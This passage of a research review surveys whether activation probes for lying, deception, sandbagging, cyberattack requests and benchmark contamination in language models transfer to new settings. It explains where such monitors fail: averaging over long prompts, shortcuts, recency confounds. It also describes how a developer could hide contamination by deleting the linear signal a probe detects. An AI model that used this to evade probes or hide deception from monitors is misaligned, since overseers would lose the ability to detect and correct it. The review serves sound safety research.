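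More shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the three separate tests but 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

What counts as a failure here is also disputed. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user reads the same falsehood whether or not the character the model is playing believes it. But someone who wants to know what the character believes could call a probe correct when it marks the flat-earther's answer as sincere.

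### When the information is still there

A probe can also fail because of how it combines information from different parts of a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The prompts used to train the probes and set the alarm threshold were short. The team then tested the probes on other short prompts and on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with an attack request placed before, after or between large amounts of code. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

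| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

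Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each token of an attack request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 others averages +2. If the same request appears in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

The probe in the second row has the same form and training as the first, but its final step takes the highest value of a moving average along the prompt instead of the average over the whole prompt. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks, compared with 99.1% for the first probe. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to detect these attacks, and the linear scores still reflected it.

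Taking the highest token score instead makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but raised an alarm on 44% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging within short windows was a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

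In other cases, the probe fails because of its weights. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception in scenarios where a character has a motive to lie. They then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 on insider-trading scenarios where the model reported to a manager, 0.874 on insider-trading scenarios where the model answered a direct question, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

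To check whether information about deception was missing, the researchers trained new probes on each of the three datasets, using only 100 principal components of the original training data, the directions in which its activations varied most. The new probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950 on held-out examples, so these directions contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets.

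They then searched for components that would help a probe trained only on the original scenarios. Starting from none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on each new dataset. The probe reached 0.929 on the trading reports with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Because the search used labels from the new datasets, these scores are an upper limit on what is achievable without them. They still show that the original data could have produced a much better probe. As a control, they selected the same number of components by variance, and the resulting probes did far worse on both datasets.

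A language model rated the components without using labels from the new datasets. It read the training examples at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. The 19 components with the best ratings raised the score on the trading reports to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the upper limit. On sandbagging, they raised the score to 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap. It is unknown whether the method works beyond this one model and one set of training scenarios.

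### A shortcut or a different encoding?

A probe that fails on new data may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned the right property in a form the model doesn't use in the new setting. Von Klinski and colleagues cite research in which the directions that separate true from false statements depended on context and could change a great deal over a conversation.

Both explanations can produce the same score. Let $w$ be the probe's weights and $\delta$ the average difference between true and false examples in the new setting. The average difference in their scores is $w\cdot\delta$. This is close to zero if $w$ points along a shortcut that is absent from the new data, or if $w$ points along the direction for truth in the old setting and the model uses a perpendicular direction in the new one.

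Training a new probe in the new setting shows whether the information is available there, but a high score is consistent with either a shared encoding or a different one. Looking for a single direction that works in both settings is more useful. If one exists, the model encodes the property in a shared form and the first probe missed it. The component search found something close to this for deception, producing probes whose weights came from the old data and which worked on the new data. If no such direction is found, a different encoding becomes more likely, though the search may have been too limited.

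Researchers can also test for a shortcut within the original setting by adding examples in which the shortcut and the property disagree. If the probe follows the shortcut on those examples, the shortcut can explain the failure without assuming that the model encodes the property differently in another setting.

A score far below 0.5 is harder to explain by a different encoding of truth, because the model would have to encode it in roughly the opposite direction. A probe that detects compliance, however, should score below 0.5 when truth and compliance conflict.

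### Two real differences that are easy to misname

A probe can transfer well to new examples and still detect something other than the property it is named for, such as the order in which the model was trained on the data. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six similar sets of facts about named entities. Linear probes could then distinguish entities in early sets from those in late sets with about 90% accuracy, even for entities not in the probes' own training data.

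A probe may therefore be able to separate any two sets of entities just because the model learned about them at different times. Suppose researchers train a model on true facts about some invented people, then on false facts about others, and train a probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe could score well on held-out people by detecting which group the model learned about more recently. Neither testing on held-out people nor shuffling the labels would reveal this, but training a second model on the false facts first would, because a probe that detects recency would then give the opposite answers.

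A similar problem affects probes for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. Such a probe is trained to distinguish a benchmark's questions from others that were not in the model's training data. If it succeeds on held-out questions, the two sets do differ, but the probe may be detecting differences in the text rather than whether the model was trained on it.

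*Excess Separability* tested a classifier that used only surface features of the text on WikiMIA, a popular dataset for testing whether a model was trained on a given text. WikiMIA compares Wikipedia passages about events before a model's training cutoff with passages about later events, and the classifier told the two sets apart about 86% of the time. An earlier contamination probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on this dataset, which is not evidence of memory if a classifier can do better from the text alone. The same probe scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had inserted benchmark questions into the training data once or twice. In those tests, the seen and unseen questions came from the same source.

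A contamination probe has to beat the best classifier that uses only the text. But subtracting one accuracy from the other is unreliable, because the result depends on how well the researcher built the text classifier. In simulations without contamination, the probe appeared to beat a classifier with 96 features 3% of the time and one with 1,200 features 98.8% of the time. The larger classifier had too many features for the amount of data, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, which made it easy to beat.

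The better solution is to use seen and unseen questions whose text does not differ systematically. For one 1.4-billion-parameter model, the developers had inserted a random subset of a benchmark's questions into the training data. The text classifier was right only about 51% of the time on these questions, as expected from a random split. The paper then tested how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer, compared with a baseline from unseen questions. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after allowing for random variation in the baseline. That test used questions that appeared 7 times in the training data. Questions that appeared 50 times gave weaker results, although memorization should have made them stronger.

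None of the tests detected contamination, although the model had certainly trained on the questions. This single-author preprint gives good reasons to distrust high scores on WikiMIA. Its negative results are weaker evidence, because the method can miss small effects and a linear probe may not detect the signal at all.

### Probes that do transfer

Two older lie-detection probes did fairly well in the role-play test. The one trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.906 with different prompts and 0.901 with the same one, and the one trained on statements in a chat scored 0.899 and 0.885. Both still failed the compliance test. An ordinary linear probe, with no special choice of components, produced the insider-trading result of 0.874, and the best Gemini probes detected attacks in prompts far longer than any in their training data.

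Probes can also learn from very few examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-9b activations to detect spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct activations to detect dishonest answers. They combined one to ten positive examples with many negative ones (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers). Compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

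With three spam emails and 1,750 others, the chance loss is only 0.013 nats. For their linear probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight in the loss, which raises the chance loss to 0.693 nats. They also scored every probe on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by a language model improved the probes about as much as doubling it with real spam. Performance fell with ten or twenty times as many generated emails, apparently because the probes learned the style of those emails.

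A probe that works after three positive examples cannot have memorised much about spam, so the model's activations must make spam easy to detect. The signal the probe uses could still be a shortcut, however. When the team tested the email probes on text messages, the benefit of the extra negatives mostly disappeared. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered both measures slightly. Larger Qwen3 models usually needed fewer positive examples, and their probes tended to transfer better to text messages, with some exceptions.

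### Intervening on the probed direction

Transfer tests only read the activations. To find out whether a model uses what the probe detects, researchers change the activations along the probed direction $w$ and let the model continue. They can add a multiple of it, or remove it:

$$h_{\text{added}} = h+\alpha w, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

After the component along $w$ is removed, the probe gives every example the same score. If the removal changes the model's answers in the expected way, and an equally large change in a random direction affects them much less, then the model's output depends on something along $w$. No transfer score can show this dependence.

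An intervention can also help identify which property the direction represents, but only on examples where the candidate properties predict different results. In the bracket test, a push along a direction for truth should make "(13)" more probable, while a push along one for compliance should favour "[11]". On an ordinary question, the true answer is also the compliant one, so both pushes would have the same effect and the test could not distinguish between the two properties.

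The best direction for reading a property from a model's activations can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations contains the signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are $(1,-1)$, although the property affects only the first number. Adding a multiple of $(1,-1)$ also changes the second number and can produce activations that never occur naturally. To change the property, it is safer to add a multiple of the difference between the two classes' average activations, which here points along $(1,0)$.

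If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may not use the property, or it may have the same information elsewhere. *Excess Separability* warns that a developer could hide contamination by deleting the linear signal that a probe would find, while the model keeps its unfair advantage on the benchmark.

Earlier experiments have changed models' behaviour by intervening on a probed direction. Yoo and Skapars cite one in which a single direction controlled whether a model refused requests, but they did not run such a test on their own transferable components, so it is unknown whether Llama uses them when it deceives. Even a successful intervention would need to be repeated on the new datasets, because a direction that changes a model's answers in one setting may have no effect in another.
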